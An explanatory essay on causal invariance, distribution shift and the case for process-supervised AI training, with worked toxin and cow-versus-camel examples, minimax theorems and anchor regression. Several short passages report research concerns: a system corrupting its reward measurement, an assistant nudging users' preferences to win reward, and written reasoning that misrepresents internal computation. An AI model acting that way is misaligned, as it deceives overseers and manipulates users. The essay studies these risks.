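# Causal invariance and the claim that understood methods extrapolate

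## The argument and its four premises

Causal invariance is the tendency of cause-and-effect relations to keep holding when the surrounding conditions change. It underlies an argument that developers should train AI systems on methods that people understand and endorse, instead of on whatever succeeds, because understood methods are more likely to keep working in unfamiliar conditions.

Two rules could tell cows from camels in photographs. One uses the shape of the animal's body, and the other uses the landscape behind it, with green meaning cow and beige meaning camel. Both rules score well in a collection where most cows stand in pastures and most camels in deserts, but the landscape rule gets a cow on a beach wrong. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses this as a thought experiment about a neural network that learns the landscape rule because it is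 an easy way to reduce errors on the training pictures. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports a similar failure in a commercial image-labeling service. The service labeled a cow in a pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but its five most confident labels for a cow on a beach included "water" and "seashore" and no animal.

The body rule is an endorsed method, meaning that people have examined its steps and judged them sound, whether or not anyone has checked its results. A method is selected for success when people keep it because its results scored well, whether or not anyone knows why they did. These are two grounds for trusting a method, and a single method can have both. For example, a network that training selected purely for its score might turn out to use body shape. The argument concerns what to expect from a method when people know only its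 score.

### Outcome supervision and process supervision

Outcome supervision trains a system by scoring its final results, while process supervision scores the steps it takes to reach them. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two on school arithmetic in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. One problem asks how many face masks a man uses every two days if he changes his mask twice every time he goes out and goes out three times a day. A language model correctly worked out six masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", doubled the six and got the correct answer, 12. Outcome supervision rewards the whole solution, but process supervision marks the nonsensical step as a mistake.

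In the notation of *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the outcome reward for a problem $x$ and an answer $y$ is

$$R_{\text{out}}(x, y) = \mathbf{1}\{y \text{ is correct}\},$$

which is 1 if a checker accepts the answer and 0 otherwise. The process reward adds up a score $r_t$ for each of the $T$ steps, given the problem and the steps $z_{1:t}$ written so far:

$$R_{\text{proc}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(x, z_{1:t}).$$

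Outcome rewards are easy to collect when a program can check the answers, but they don't show which step went wrong. Step rewards do, but they are harder to collect and easier for a system to exploit if the scoring is faulty. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), a study of small language models, connects outcome rewards with the cow problem because a model rewarded only for final answers can learn to rely on memorized patterns and surface cues unrelated to correct reasoning. Step rewards can also encourage long chains of unnecessary reasoning.

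### Distribution shift and causal models

A distribution shift is a difference between a system's training conditions and the conditions in which people use it. An environment, or domain, is one set of data-collection conditions, such as a particular hospital, country or year. In-distribution performance is a system's performance under its training conditions, and out-of-distribution performance is its performance under different ones.

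Wildlife cameras give a clean example because each camera stays in one place and its background hardly changes. Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures from ten camera sites in the American Southwest. It mislabeled 19% of the animals in new pictures from those sites, and 41% in pictures from nine other sites in the region with much the same mix of species. When they cropped every picture to a box around the animal, which removes most of the landscape, errors fell to 8% at the familiar sites and 20% at the new ones. The error rate was still more than twice as high at the new sites, so scenery is probably only part of what had changed between sites.

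Researchers use causes to explain why one rule should survive a shift and another should not. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello et al., 2021) gives the example of storks, whose numbers predict human birth rates in Europe reasonably well, though importing storks would not be expected to raise a country's birth rate. A statistical model of storks and births describes an association that holds while conditions stay the same, but it can't be used to predict what happens if someone changes the stork population. Schölkopf and colleagues propose treating distribution shifts as interventions of this kind, in which something has altered one part of the process that generates the data, deliberately or not.

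A structural causal model makes that idea exact. It is a set of equations, one for each variable, saying how the variable's direct causes and chance produce it. Arjovsky and colleagues use a model with three variables:

$$X_1 \leftarrow N_1, \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + N_Y, \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + N_2.$$

The arrow means that the right-hand side produces the left-hand side, and the $N$ terms are independent random noise. For example, let $X_1$ be a patient's exposure to a toxin, $Y$ the severity of the resulting illness, and $X_2$ an instrument's reading of a symptom. Each equation is a mechanism. An intervention creates a new environment by replacing one or more equations and leaving the others unchanged.

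Suppose that $N_1$ and $N_Y$ have variance 10 and $N_2$ has variance 1. The linear rule that predicts severity with the smallest average squared error is then

$$\hat{Y} = \tfrac{1}{11} X_1 + \tfrac{10}{11} X_2.$$

The rule relies heavily on the symptom because the symptom reading is nearly a direct measurement of the illness. Its average squared error is about 0.9. Predicting from exposure alone, with $\hat{Y} = X_1$, gives an error of 10, eleven times as much, so any selection for success in this environment will favor the symptom. If the instrument breaks and $X_2$ reads one million for every patient (a replacement that Arjovsky and colleagues also consider), the rule that uses the symptom predicts severities above 900,000. The exposure rule still has an error of 10, since the mechanism that produces the illness hasn't changed.

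The link between symptom and illness is an unstable correlation, an association that helps prediction in the training environments but can weaken or reverse elsewhere. Such a correlation need not be a coincidence like the one with storks. Here the symptom is an anti-causal feature, meaning an input that is an effect of the thing predicted, and a doctor has good reason to use it while the instrument works.

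### Where the argument comes from

The case for judging AI systems by their process comes largely from a 2022 essay by Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought, a research organization then building an AI research assistant. They observe that people often trust a result because of the reasoning behind it, without having seen results on very similar tasks. For example, engineers were confident in the James Webb Space Telescope because they understood its modules and its deployment plan. Programmers reason about what each function and line of a program does. Archaeologists date the earliest stone tools from the surrounding sediment, whose iron-bearing minerals record the earth's magnetic field at the time.

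These examples support the claim that people can combine parts they know into a whole that nobody has tried, and have good grounds for expecting it to work. This is a kind of extrapolation, and it is the part of the essay that the argument from causal invariance needs. The examples separate reasoning from results less sharply than they might seem to, because engineers learned much of what they understand about a telescope's modules by testing modules.

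This is not the essay's main reason for preferring process, however. Ought gives two others. For some important tasks, such as forecasting a policy's effects over decades, outcomes arrive too late to be useful for training. When outcomes are available, a capable system may learn to raise its score by corrupting the measurement. Ought describes supervising process as "safety by construction" because people would understand each component's role and have an argument that the component fills it.

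*Thoughts on Process-Based Supervision* traces the idea through an essay by Holden Karnofsky, who credits it mainly to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. It also notes that a version is now called MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

The idea of endorsement entered the discussion through work on mathematical reasoning. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) says that process supervision benefits alignment by directly training a model to produce reasoning that humans endorse. The accompanying paper, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), makes the same point and cites Stuhlmüller and Byun for it. Neither document says that human endorsement makes a method keep working under distribution shift.

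In a short comment under the Alignment Forum copy of the Ought essay, a reader made the connection to distribution shift explicit. The reader wrote that optimizing only for outcomes on some training distribution, without insight into the process behind them, risks undesired behavior out of distribution, and that whoever maintains such a system would probably worry about this even if they gave no thought to catastrophic risks. The comment offers no mechanism or evidence. The literature on causal models can supply a mechanism, but whether it also supplies evidence is harder to determine.

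### The four premises

Put together, the parts give an argument with four premises:

1. Causal relations keep holding when conditions change.
2. Selection for success picks up correlations that do not keep holding, along with those that do.
3. Human endorsement tracks causal structure, in that people tend to approve methods that rest on causal relations and to reject methods that rest on unstable correlations.
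4. A system trained on endorsed steps really carries out the endorsed method.

This explicit form of the argument is a reconstruction. Arjovsky and colleagues and Schölkopf and colleagues make the claims about causes and correlations, but they do not ask whether people's approval of a method indicates its causal structure. Ought and OpenAI argue for endorsed steps, but they do not base their case on causal invariance. If causal relations are stable and endorsement identifies them, endorsed methods should tend to keep working when conditions change. If selection for success also picks up unstable correlations, endorsed methods have an advantage over ordinary training. The conclusion applies to an actual AI system only if the system does what its training steps describe.

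Some of the evidence on whether causal relations are stable is mathematical, but the theory comes close to stipulating stability. Arjovsky and colleagues count an intervention as valid only if it leaves the average value of the target, given its direct causes, unchanged. Proofs can then show that a rule built on the direct causes holds under every valid intervention, but not that the changes a hospital actually faces are valid ones. If a new variant of the toxin made the same exposure twice as harmful, the exposure rule would fail too.

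To find out what selection for success picks up, researchers train a system in some environments and test it in others, or change one feature of an image and keep the rest. The camera-trap results came from this kind of experiment. For more recent systems, *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected questions about images that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, kept the errors caused by spurious correlations, and sorted them into 124 types. The best of 15 vision-language models answered 37.1% of the resulting questions correctly. Because the questions started from one leading model's mistakes, this figure is weak evidence of how common such mistakes are. Further training on synthetic examples of these correlations raised accuracy to 78.4%, including on types left out of the training, which suggests that outcome training on more varied data can remove some of the problem by itself.

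Such experiments need care because not every error comes from an unstable correlation. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) studied CLIP, a family of models that match images to text, and found that a model recognized a bird called the water ouzel by the water around it. It also found that a model labeled a jaguar as a cheetah even though the prediction depended on the animal and not on the background.

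The evidence on whether people's endorsement of a method tracks causal structure comes from studies of causal judgment and from the record of methods that experts approved. The examples so far are mixed. People readily recognize that storks don't cause births, despite the correlation. But doctors endorse diagnosis from symptoms, which are anti-causal features (effects of the disease), and they are right to do so in most of the conditions they work in. An endorsed method therefore need not rely on causal features, and the premise should be weakened to the claim that people notice which correlations are fragile, and when.

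Testing the claim that a trained system carries out the endorsed method requires experiments on the system itself. Researchers can alter its written steps and see whether the answer changes, or examine its internal computation. Uesato and colleagues give a basic reason to doubt the claim, which is that a model's written steps need not represent its internal reasoning, most of which happens in the network's activations. For example, a model could write out the body-shape rule but base its answer on the landscape.

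### Accuracy, predictability and safety

People who favor endorsed methods may be claiming that these methods give right answers more often, that people can tell in advance where the methods will fail, or that using them is less likely to cause serious harm. Evidence for one claim does not necessarily support the others.

The stone tools show that one method can be more accurate than another but less predictable. If a flood carried a tool into an older layer of sediment, the archaeologists' method would give the wrong date. Understanding the method doesn't make it more accurate, but archaeologists know that it assumes an undisturbed layer, so they know to look for signs of disturbance. A network that dated tools from photographs might be right more often but give no warning when it was wrong.

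Understanding does not guarantee predictability either. Ivan Vendrov, commenting on the Ought essay, doubts that process-based systems remain easier to reason about as they grow more complex. He thinks that if he knew what outcome a system was optimized for and in what environment, he could probably predict its failures better than those of an equally capable program with thousands of human-written lines. He adds that it is probably easier to automatically generate inputs that break a machine-learning system, and so to guard against them. The cow classifier partly supports his view. Anyone who knew that its training pictures showed cows only in pastures could have guessed that a beach would cause trouble, but they would first have had to notice the pastures among the many regularities in a large dataset.

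Safety is even less closely tied to either. A well-understood procedure for making a poison works reliably in new places and has predictable results, but it is not safe. And one of the main safety arguments for process supervision does not depend on distribution shift. Uesato and colleagues describe an assistant that is trained to maximize total user satisfaction and could get more reward by nudging users toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead score each action by itself, later changes in users' preferences add nothing to the reward for the action that caused them, so training does not favor the nudge. Process supervision would have this benefit even if conditions never changed and supervising the steps did not improve the answers.

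Lightman and colleagues make two of the claims about process supervision. They report that it trained a better judge of mathematical solutions than outcome supervision did, and they call it "inherently safer". They support the accuracy claim with experiments on problems with checkable answers, and say it is unknown how far those results extend beyond mathematics. They support the safety claim only with an argument about what the training rewards.

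## Why causes keep predicting when conditions change

Economists relied on the stability of causes long before machine-learning researchers did, because they wanted to forecast the effects of untried policies. In *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, Bühlmann (2020) traces the idea that causal variables give stable predictions to a 1943 paper by the economist Trygve Haavelmo.

### Autonomy, policy and intervention

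Haavelmo (1944) called this stability autonomy in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*. A relation is autonomous to the extent that it continues to hold when other parts of the system change. He gave the example of a car whose speed is tested on a flat, dry road. The tests would give an accurate formula linking the position of the gas pedal to the car's top speed, and a driver could use it every day. But the formula would fail as soon as some working part of the car changed, so its accuracy on the flat road doesn't show how autonomous it is. The physical laws behind the engine's parts would still hold, so they are more autonomous than the formula.

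Robert Lucas applied this idea to policy models in a 1976 paper, *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique*. He warned that a new policy changes how people make decisions, and so changes any equation that economists have fitted to past decisions. For example, past data showed lower unemployment in periods of higher inflation, which suggested that a government could create jobs by letting prices rise. Lucas argued that this pattern depended on what people expected. Firms and workers who did not foresee a general rise in prices might mistake it for a rise in the value of their own goods or labor, and produce more. Under a policy of steady inflation, they would learn to expect it, and the extra jobs would disappear.

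Surprise inflation may really have caused extra hiring under the old policy, so a relation can be causal and still fail when someone changes the policy around it. The philosopher James Woodward's account of causation in *Making Things Happen* (2003) allows for this. He counts a relation between two variables as causal if it continues to hold under at least some interventions on the first variable, where an intervention is a change that can affect the second variable only through the first. Turning a barometer's needle by hand does not bring a storm, so the link from reading to storm is not causal. Pulling harder on a spring does stretch it further, in proportion to the force, until the spring deforms, so the spring law is causal within a limited range. If Woodward is right, causal relations by definition hold under some changes, but which changes those are has to be worked out in each case.

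The principle of independent mechanisms extends the idea from single relations to whole systems. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) describes a system as a set of autonomous modules, where changing one does not change the others and knowing one gives no information about the others.

In the toxin example, exposure $X_1$ and the noise $N_Y$ in severity $Y$ both have variance 10. Suppose that a factory closes in one district and leaks in another, so that the variance of exposure rises to 40. The best forecast of severity from exposure is still $\hat{Y} = X_1$, but the multiplier for estimating exposure from severity has to change from 0.5 to 0.8. That multiplier depends on both how exposure arises and how exposure causes illness, so it changes when either of them does.

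Schölkopf and colleagues also use the principle to derive the hypothesis that when conditions change, usually only a few mechanisms have changed. They call this sparse mechanism shift. The modest argument for it, as stated in *Learning Independent Causal Mechanisms* (2017), is that if one mechanism changes, there is no reason for the others to change too. This is a sensible default for toxins and measuring instruments. But Lucas's workers noticed the new policy and adapted to it, so the principle is probably least reliable where some of the mechanisms consist of people responding to the rest of the system.

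### The worst-case theorem

A mathematical result makes the link between causes and robustness precise. Suppose that a developer does not know what the new conditions will be, and rates each prediction rule by its largest average error over a whole set $\mathcal{P}$ of possible conditions. A rule that makes this largest error as small as possible is called minimax. For linear rules and squared error, the theorem is that the rule built on the direct causes of $Y$ is minimax:

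$$\beta_{\text{causal}} \in \arg\min_{\beta} \; \sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; \mathbb{E}_P\left[(Y - \beta^\top X)^2\right].$$

The theorem needs strong assumptions. The data must include all the direct causes of the target. The target's mechanism, including the distribution of its noise, must stay the same. And $\mathcal{P}$ must contain changes of any size to the other variables, including changes that remove an input's connection with the target.

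In the toxin example, no rule has a lower worst-case error than the exposure rule, $\hat{Y} = X_1$. Its only error comes from the noise in the illness itself, so its mean squared error is 10 whatever happens to exposure or to the instrument. If the instrument breaks and produces random numbers unrelated to the patient, its reading is useless and no rule can have an error below 10. Every rule therefore has a worst-case error of at least 10.

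Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, prove a slightly more general version. Their rule may use any set of inputs whose relation to the target is the same in all conditions, and the direct causes are one such set as long as nobody intervenes on the target. Meinshausen (2018), in *Causality from a Distributional Robustness Point of View*, gives a version in which interventions can set the inputs to any values. Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, explain that his version applies to a new hospital or country only if the recorded features include every direct cause and the new conditions are an intervention on only those features. They accept the theorem but doubt that real datasets meet its assumptions, and their tests support that doubt.

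Nobody can confirm the central assumption in advance. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues point out that a developer can test whether a relation was the same in all the training environments, but not whether it will be the same in the next one. They believe no substantive guarantee about unseen conditions is possible without an assumption like this. Bühlmann calls the proof that direct causes predict invariantly "trivial", since the assumption nearly states the result. The harder and more informative part of the theorem shows that no other rule offers a better guarantee.

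Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also have a result about average error, which a worst-case guarantee doesn't cover. It applies to a model in which one input is an effect of the target and the strength of that effect varies at random between environments. If the effect is as likely to be negative as positive, the causal rule's average error is no higher than that of a rule fitted to all the inputs. If the effect usually has the same sign, as with a symptom, the causal rule is guaranteed a lower average error only when the strength varies enough.

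### What each kind of change does

It is worth working the toxin example through, because the two rules fail under opposite conditions. Call the rule that fits the training data best, $\hat{Y} = \tfrac{1}{11}X_1 + \tfrac{10}{11}X_2$, the combined rule. Substituting $X_2 = Y + N_2$ and $Y = X_1 + N_Y$ gives its error:

$$Y - \hat{Y} = \tfrac{1}{11}N_Y - \tfrac{10}{11}N_2.$$

If the noise in the reading has variance $v$, the mean squared error is therefore $(10 + 100v)/121$, which is 0.91 under training conditions.

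| Change from training conditions | Exposure rule | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.91 |
| Exposure varies four times as much | 10 | 0.91 |
| Variance of the noise in the reading rises from 1 to 12 | 10 | 10 |
| Reading reverses: $X_2 = -Y + N_2$ | 10 | 70.3 |
| Effect of exposure reverses: $Y = -X_1 + N_Y$ | 50 | 1.24 |

Both rules still work when the spread of exposure changes. The new patients look different from the training patients, but every relation the rules rely on is intact. A large, visible distribution shift can therefore be harmless, and it is hard to judge the harm from the size of a shift without knowing which mechanism changed.

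The combined rule remains more accurate than the exposure rule until the variance of the instrument's noise grows twelvefold. Constant miscalibration also reduces its advantage. An instrument that reads $c$ units too high adds $100c^2/121$ to the combined rule's error, and the two rules become equally accurate when $c$ is about 3.3. Patients' readings ordinarily have a standard deviation of about 4.6, so this is a serious fault that a well-run clinic would probably notice. Up to that point, a hospital that used only the cause of the illness would be giving up accuracy for protection it did not need.

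When the reading reverses, the combined rule shifts its prediction in the wrong direction for every patient. Its error becomes $\tfrac{20}{11}X_1 + \tfrac{21}{11}N_Y - \tfrac{10}{11}N_2$, with a mean square of $(4000 + 4410 + 100)/121 = 70.3$. Always predicting the average severity would do much better, with a mean squared error of 20. The first premise describes this type of failure, which good performance in training does not reveal.

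In the last row, the advantage shifts to the combined rule. The mechanism of the illness has changed, perhaps because doctors now give a powerful antidote to the most exposed patients. The exposure rule's error rises from 10 to $4 \times 10 + 10 = 50$. The combined rule's error barely rises, to $(50 + 100)/121 = 1.24$, because the symptom follows the illness however the illness came about. For the same reason, a thermometer detects a fever from an infection that no doctor has seen before, whereas a forecast from known causes would miss it. An anti-causal feature can therefore be the more robust input when the way the target arises changes.

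None of this contradicts the theorem, because the theorem doesn't cover the change in the last row. But the premise that "causal relations keep holding" is too loose. A causal rule keeps working when the target's own mechanism stays the same, and anyone relying on the rule needs grounds for thinking that it has.

### Missing causes and unfamiliar values

The requirement to observe every direct cause is easy to overlook. Suppose frailty also affects severity but nobody records it, so it counts as part of the noise $N_Y$. At a hospital with frailer patients, severity might be 5 units higher at every level of exposure. The biology is the same, but the exposure rule's error rises from 10 to 35, while the combined rule's error rises only to 1.1. From the hospital's data alone, we couldn't distinguish this case from a change in the target's mechanism.

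*A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) extends the theorem to systems with hidden causes. The true causal function is still minimax if at least one of the possible changes makes the inputs independent of the hidden causes, as randomly assigning exposure would. But a developer may be unable to find that function. For example, if frail people tend to live near the factory, a regression of severity on exposure will count some of the harm from frailty as harm from the toxin.

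Christiansen and colleagues also prove a limit on extrapolation that applies even when a developer has identified the causes and measured their effects exactly. Training data determine the causal function only at values that occurred in training. Suppose all recorded exposures to a toxin were between 0 and 10. The data would be the same whether the harm keeps rising in a straight line above 10 or levels off, so no algorithm could predict from those data what an exposure of 20 would do. If the class of possible functions is flexible enough, extrapolation requires an assumption about the function's shape, such as that it continues as a straight line beyond the data.

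A causal rule can extrapolate in two senses. It may keep working in a new place because the same mechanism operates there on familiar values. To keep working at unfamiliar values, it also needs the right functional form, and knowing which variables are causes does not provide that. A toxicologist who knows how a poison binds to cells might be able to work out the functional form, but that knowledge is a different kind of understanding from having a correct causal diagram.

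### Compromises for bounded shifts

Changes of any size make for a clean theorem, but most real changes have limits. Suppose that a hospital is confident that the variance of the noise in the reading will never exceed some value $V$, and expects no other change. The linear rule with the best worst case is then

$$\hat{Y} = \frac{V}{10+V}\,X_1 + \frac{10}{10+V}\,X_2, \qquad \text{with worst-case error } \frac{10V}{10+V}.$$

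Setting $V = 1$ gives back the combined rule. As $V$ grows, the weight on the reading shrinks toward zero and the formula approaches the exposure rule, so the causal rule is one end of a range of rules, each suited to a different amount of expected change.

With $V = 12$ the weights are 6/11 and 5/11. If the noise variance reaches 12, this compromise has an error of 5.5, compared with 10 for both the exposure rule and the combined rule. Its error under training conditions is 3.2. But the hospital has to guess $V$ correctly, because the compromise does worse than the exposure rule if the variance goes above 34. Christiansen and colleagues prove the general version. If the actual changes fall within the set a minimax rule was designed for, its worst-case error is no higher than the causal function's, but it can be higher if they fall outside that set.

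Anchor regression is a way of finding such compromises from data. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, start with a variable $A$, the anchor, that records where or when each case came from and that nothing else in the system influences. A clinic's identity would do. The method chooses coefficients $b$ by

$$b^{\gamma} = \arg\min_b \; \mathbb{E}\left[\left((\mathrm{Id}-P_A)(Y - X^\top b)\right)^2\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\left(P_A(Y - X^\top b)\right)^2\right].$$

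Here $Y - X^\top b$ is the prediction error. $P_A$ keeps the part of the error that the anchor predicts, such as the average error at each clinic, and $\mathrm{Id} - P_A$ keeps the rest. With $\gamma = 1$, the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error. A larger $\gamma$ more heavily penalizes errors that differ systematically between clinics.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that this penalized training error equals the worst-case error over a set of future shifts. These shifts are in the directions in which the anchor moved the system during training, and their squared size is at most $\gamma$ times the training average. For example, suppose that half of the noise variance in the symptom reading comes from calibration differences between clinics. Anchor regression with $\gamma = 23$ then gives the weights 6/11 and 5/11, which minimize the worst-case error for calibration errors of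 up to about 3.4 units.

The protection covers only what varied in training. If all the training clinics had calibrated their instruments identically, the penalty would have no calibration differences to act on, so a larger $\gamma$ would not reduce the weight on the reading. Anchor regression also does not guarantee protection against a reversed reading, because the reversal changes an equation's slope instead of adding a constant to it.

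Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a hidden cause $H$:

$$X \leftarrow A + H + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y \leftarrow X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y,$$

where $A$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random, and $H$ and the noise terms have variance 1. The causal coefficient of $X$ is 1. Ordinary least squares gives 5/3, because $X$ carries some information about $H$. Now replace $A$ with a constant shift of size $t$. The causal coefficient has an error of 5 at every $t$. Least squares starts at 3.2 when $t$ is zero and reaches 5 when $t$ is 2. Anchor regression with $\gamma = 5$ starts at 4.0 and stays below 5 until $t$ is about 3.5, more than three times the size of the shifts in the training data. So a cautious learner can do better than the causal coefficient over a wide range of moderate shifts, even when someone hands over the correct causal coefficient for free.

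In a companion example, the hidden cause itself shifts, and the causal coefficient does worse than both least squares and anchor regression however large the shift is. For linear models, *Causality-oriented robustness* (2023) proves that the causal rule remains minimax when the inputs can shift without limit and the target's own equation can shift by a bounded amount. It also proves that when both can shift without limit, every linear rule has an infinite worst-case error. In the toxin example, giving any weight to the reading exposes a rule to shifts in the instrument, but ignoring the reading leaves the rule unable to detect a change in how the illness arises.

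### Transportability

People choose minimax rules for their worst-case performance across a large set of possible hospitals. Often, though, they know which hospital comes next and something about how it differs. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim's theory of transportability uses that knowledge. An investigator draws a causal diagram and marks every variable whose mechanism might differ between the two settings. The theory gives rules for working out which conclusions from the first setting carry over and what the investigator must measure again in the second.

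In their standard example, a randomized trial in Los Angeles has measured the effect of a treatment, and New York has a different mix of ages. If age is the only relevant difference, the effect in New York is

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z),$$

where the star marks New York, $z$ is age, and $do(x)$ means that someone sets the treatment to $x$. The investigator takes the effect in each age group from the Los Angeles trial and the proportion of people in each group from New York's records. Nobody needs to repeat the trial.

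The same reasoning improves on both rules in the toxin example. Suppose that the new hospital has a different instrument but that the illness works as before. The link from exposure to severity carries over, and only the link from severity to reading needs measuring again, on some patients whose severity the hospital has established by other means. Combining the two gives

$$P^*(y \mid x_1, x_2) \propto P(y \mid x_1)\, P^*(x_2 \mid y).$$

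If the new instrument's noise has variance 12, the updated rule has an error of 5.5, compared with 10 for both old rules. If the new instrument reads in reverse, the hospital flips the sign and gets the error back down to 0.91, whereas the exposure rule would have left it at 10. This suggests that discarding every input except the causes is a rather poor use of causal understanding. The larger gain comes from knowing which link has broken, which requires people who understand the system and can check it.

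Some effects of the target are stable enough to use for prediction without adjustment. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) constructs a case with two training environments and one new one. Ten binary causes determine the target, except that a hidden factor reverses the result 20% of the time. Another input, $W$, tracks the hidden factor almost perfectly in training but is pure noise in the new environment. A third kind of input, $Z$, is an effect that copies the target 90% of the time in all three environments. A rule that uses the causes and $W$ is wrong 1% and 4% of the time in the training environments and 49% of the time in the new one. A rule that uses only the causes is wrong 20% of the time everywhere, while a rule that reports $Z$ is wrong 3% to 5% of the time everywhere. The causal rule is a bad choice here despite its stability,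 but recognizing that requires knowledge of $Z$'s mechanism or a good assumption about it.

Stable sets of inputs can differ in how badly they fail in the worst case, and *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) presents a method for choosing among them on that basis. In other cases, the diagram and the training data do not determine a rule's error in the new setting. Jalaldoust and colleagues then compute an upper bound on the error by finding, among all causal models that fit both the training data and the diagram, the one in which the rule does worst. They call this problem partial transportability. If the investigator wrongly marked a mechanism in the diagram as unchanged, the bound could be much too low.

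A small amount of data from the new setting can replace some of this knowledge. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of predicting skin cancer in a population with a different range of skin tones. Doctors know that one symptom looks different on different skin, but they don't know whether a second symptom does. That leaves two possible rules, one that uses only the causes of the cancer and one that also uses the second symptom. Data from a few diagnosed patients in the new population might show which rule to use.

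For linear models, Kostin and colleagues work out how many patients that takes. If the two candidates' average squared errors differ by $\Delta$, a well-designed procedure needs a number of labeled cases proportional to $1/\Delta$, whereas simple cross-validation may need one proportional to $1/\Delta^2$. With fewer than about $1/\Delta$ cases, no algorithm can reliably match the better candidate, even with unlimited data from the original population. Large shifts in the mechanisms tend to produce large differences in error, so partial causal knowledge is most useful when the new population is very different from the old one. When the shift is small, a few patients are not enough to identify the better candidate, but choosing the worse one adds little error.

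## What selection for success picks up

Training can pick up an unstable correlation because the correlation improves the score. This happened with the symptom reading in the toxin example and with the ink in a set of skin photographs. Doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous, and a classifier came to rely on the marks. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, point out that the doctors may have known things that a photograph doesn't show. If so, the most accurate rule for those photographs has to use the ink.

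D'Amour and colleagues are more concerned with cases where a stable rule, one that ignores the unstable correlation, would have predicted just as well, but training returned a different rule. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many rules that do about equally well on fresh data from the training conditions.

### Rules that fit equally well

Ordinary training compares a network's answers with the correct ones and adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, to reduce the average error. Developers then check the network on held-out data, which come from the same source but played no part in training. Only the answers count at either stage. If two rules $f$ and $g$ give the same answer to every input that can occur under the training conditions $P$, then their average errors are equal:

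$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(f(X), Y)] = \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(g(X), Y)] = R_P(g),$$

where $\ell$ measures how wrong an answer is. More data from the same conditions would not help. A million more pictures of cows in pastures leave the body rule and the landscape rule exactly tied. Training still returns some rule, and which one it returns depends on matters such as the network's design and its random starting values.

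An epidemic gives a clean example. D'Amour and colleagues simulated one with a standard model in which $\beta$ is the rate at which an infected person infects others and $D$ is the average number of days that a person stays infectious. Early on, almost everyone is still susceptible, so the number of infected people $I$ follows

$$\frac{dI}{dt} \approx \left(\beta - \frac{1}{D}\right) I.$$

Early case counts therefore determine only the difference $\beta - 1/D$. For example, $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does $\beta = 0.7$ with $D = 2$. The two versions fit the early weeks equally well, but about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first and less than 5% in the second. In the simulations, the forecast depended on the value of $D$ from which the fitting procedure happened to start.

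Every candidate here had the correct causal equations, so a correct causal structure alone doesn't remove the ambiguity. Epidemiologists narrow the choice with outside knowledge that the score can't provide, such as clinical data on how long patients remain infectious.

The same thing happens in large networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. Their accuracy on ordinary test pictures averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, about twenty times as large. A network's accuracy on ordinary pictures gave little indication of its accuracy on corrupted ones. A larger model trained on far more data averaged 55.5% on the pixelated pictures, but its accuracy still varied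 much more between seeds on corrupted pictures than on ordinary ones.

These spreads show that a good score doesn't determine how a network behaves elsewhere. They don't show that the worse networks relied on an unstable correlation, since a network can fail on pixelated pictures for other reasons. A genetic example comes closer to the causal question. Neighboring genetic variants often occur together in clusters, so a variant that has no effect on a trait can predict it almost as well as one that does. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors of pressure inside the eye, each using different variants to represent these clusters. The predictors were about equally accurate for British participants in a large health database, but they differed far more in accuracy for participants from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between performance in the two groups was only 0.135, so picking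 the best predictor for the British group would have been a poor way to find a good one for the others.

### Why easy rules tend to win

Among equally good rules, training usually favors those that are easy for the network to learn, a tendency known as simplicity bias. If the choice were random, training would sometimes find the stable rule by luck. When the easy rule works under the training conditions but is not the one developers intended, researchers call the result shortcut learning.

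A small calculation shows how such a bias can arise. Let $y$ be 1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and suppose that landscape and body shape each identify the animal perfectly in the training pictures. The landscape fills more of the picture and gives a signal three times as strong, so $x_1 = 3y$ for landscape and $x_2 = y$ for body. A linear model predicts

$$\hat{y} = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2,$$

and makes no error whenever $3w_1 + w_2 = 1$. The weights $(0, 1)$, which ignore the landscape, fit perfectly. However, gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight in proportion to the strength of its input. If both weights start at zero, $w_1$ is always three times $w_2$, and training ends at $w_1 = 0.3$ and $w_2 = 0.1$. The landscape then contributes 0.9 of the prediction and the body only 0.1. For a cow in a desert, the model computes $-0.9 + 0.1 = -0.8$ and answers "camel".

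The calculation does not favor features for being unstable. If the body gave the stronger signal, the same procedure would rely mostly on the body. Simplicity bias therefore makes the second premise true only for tasks where the unstable feature is easier, and nobody has measured how common those tasks are in general.

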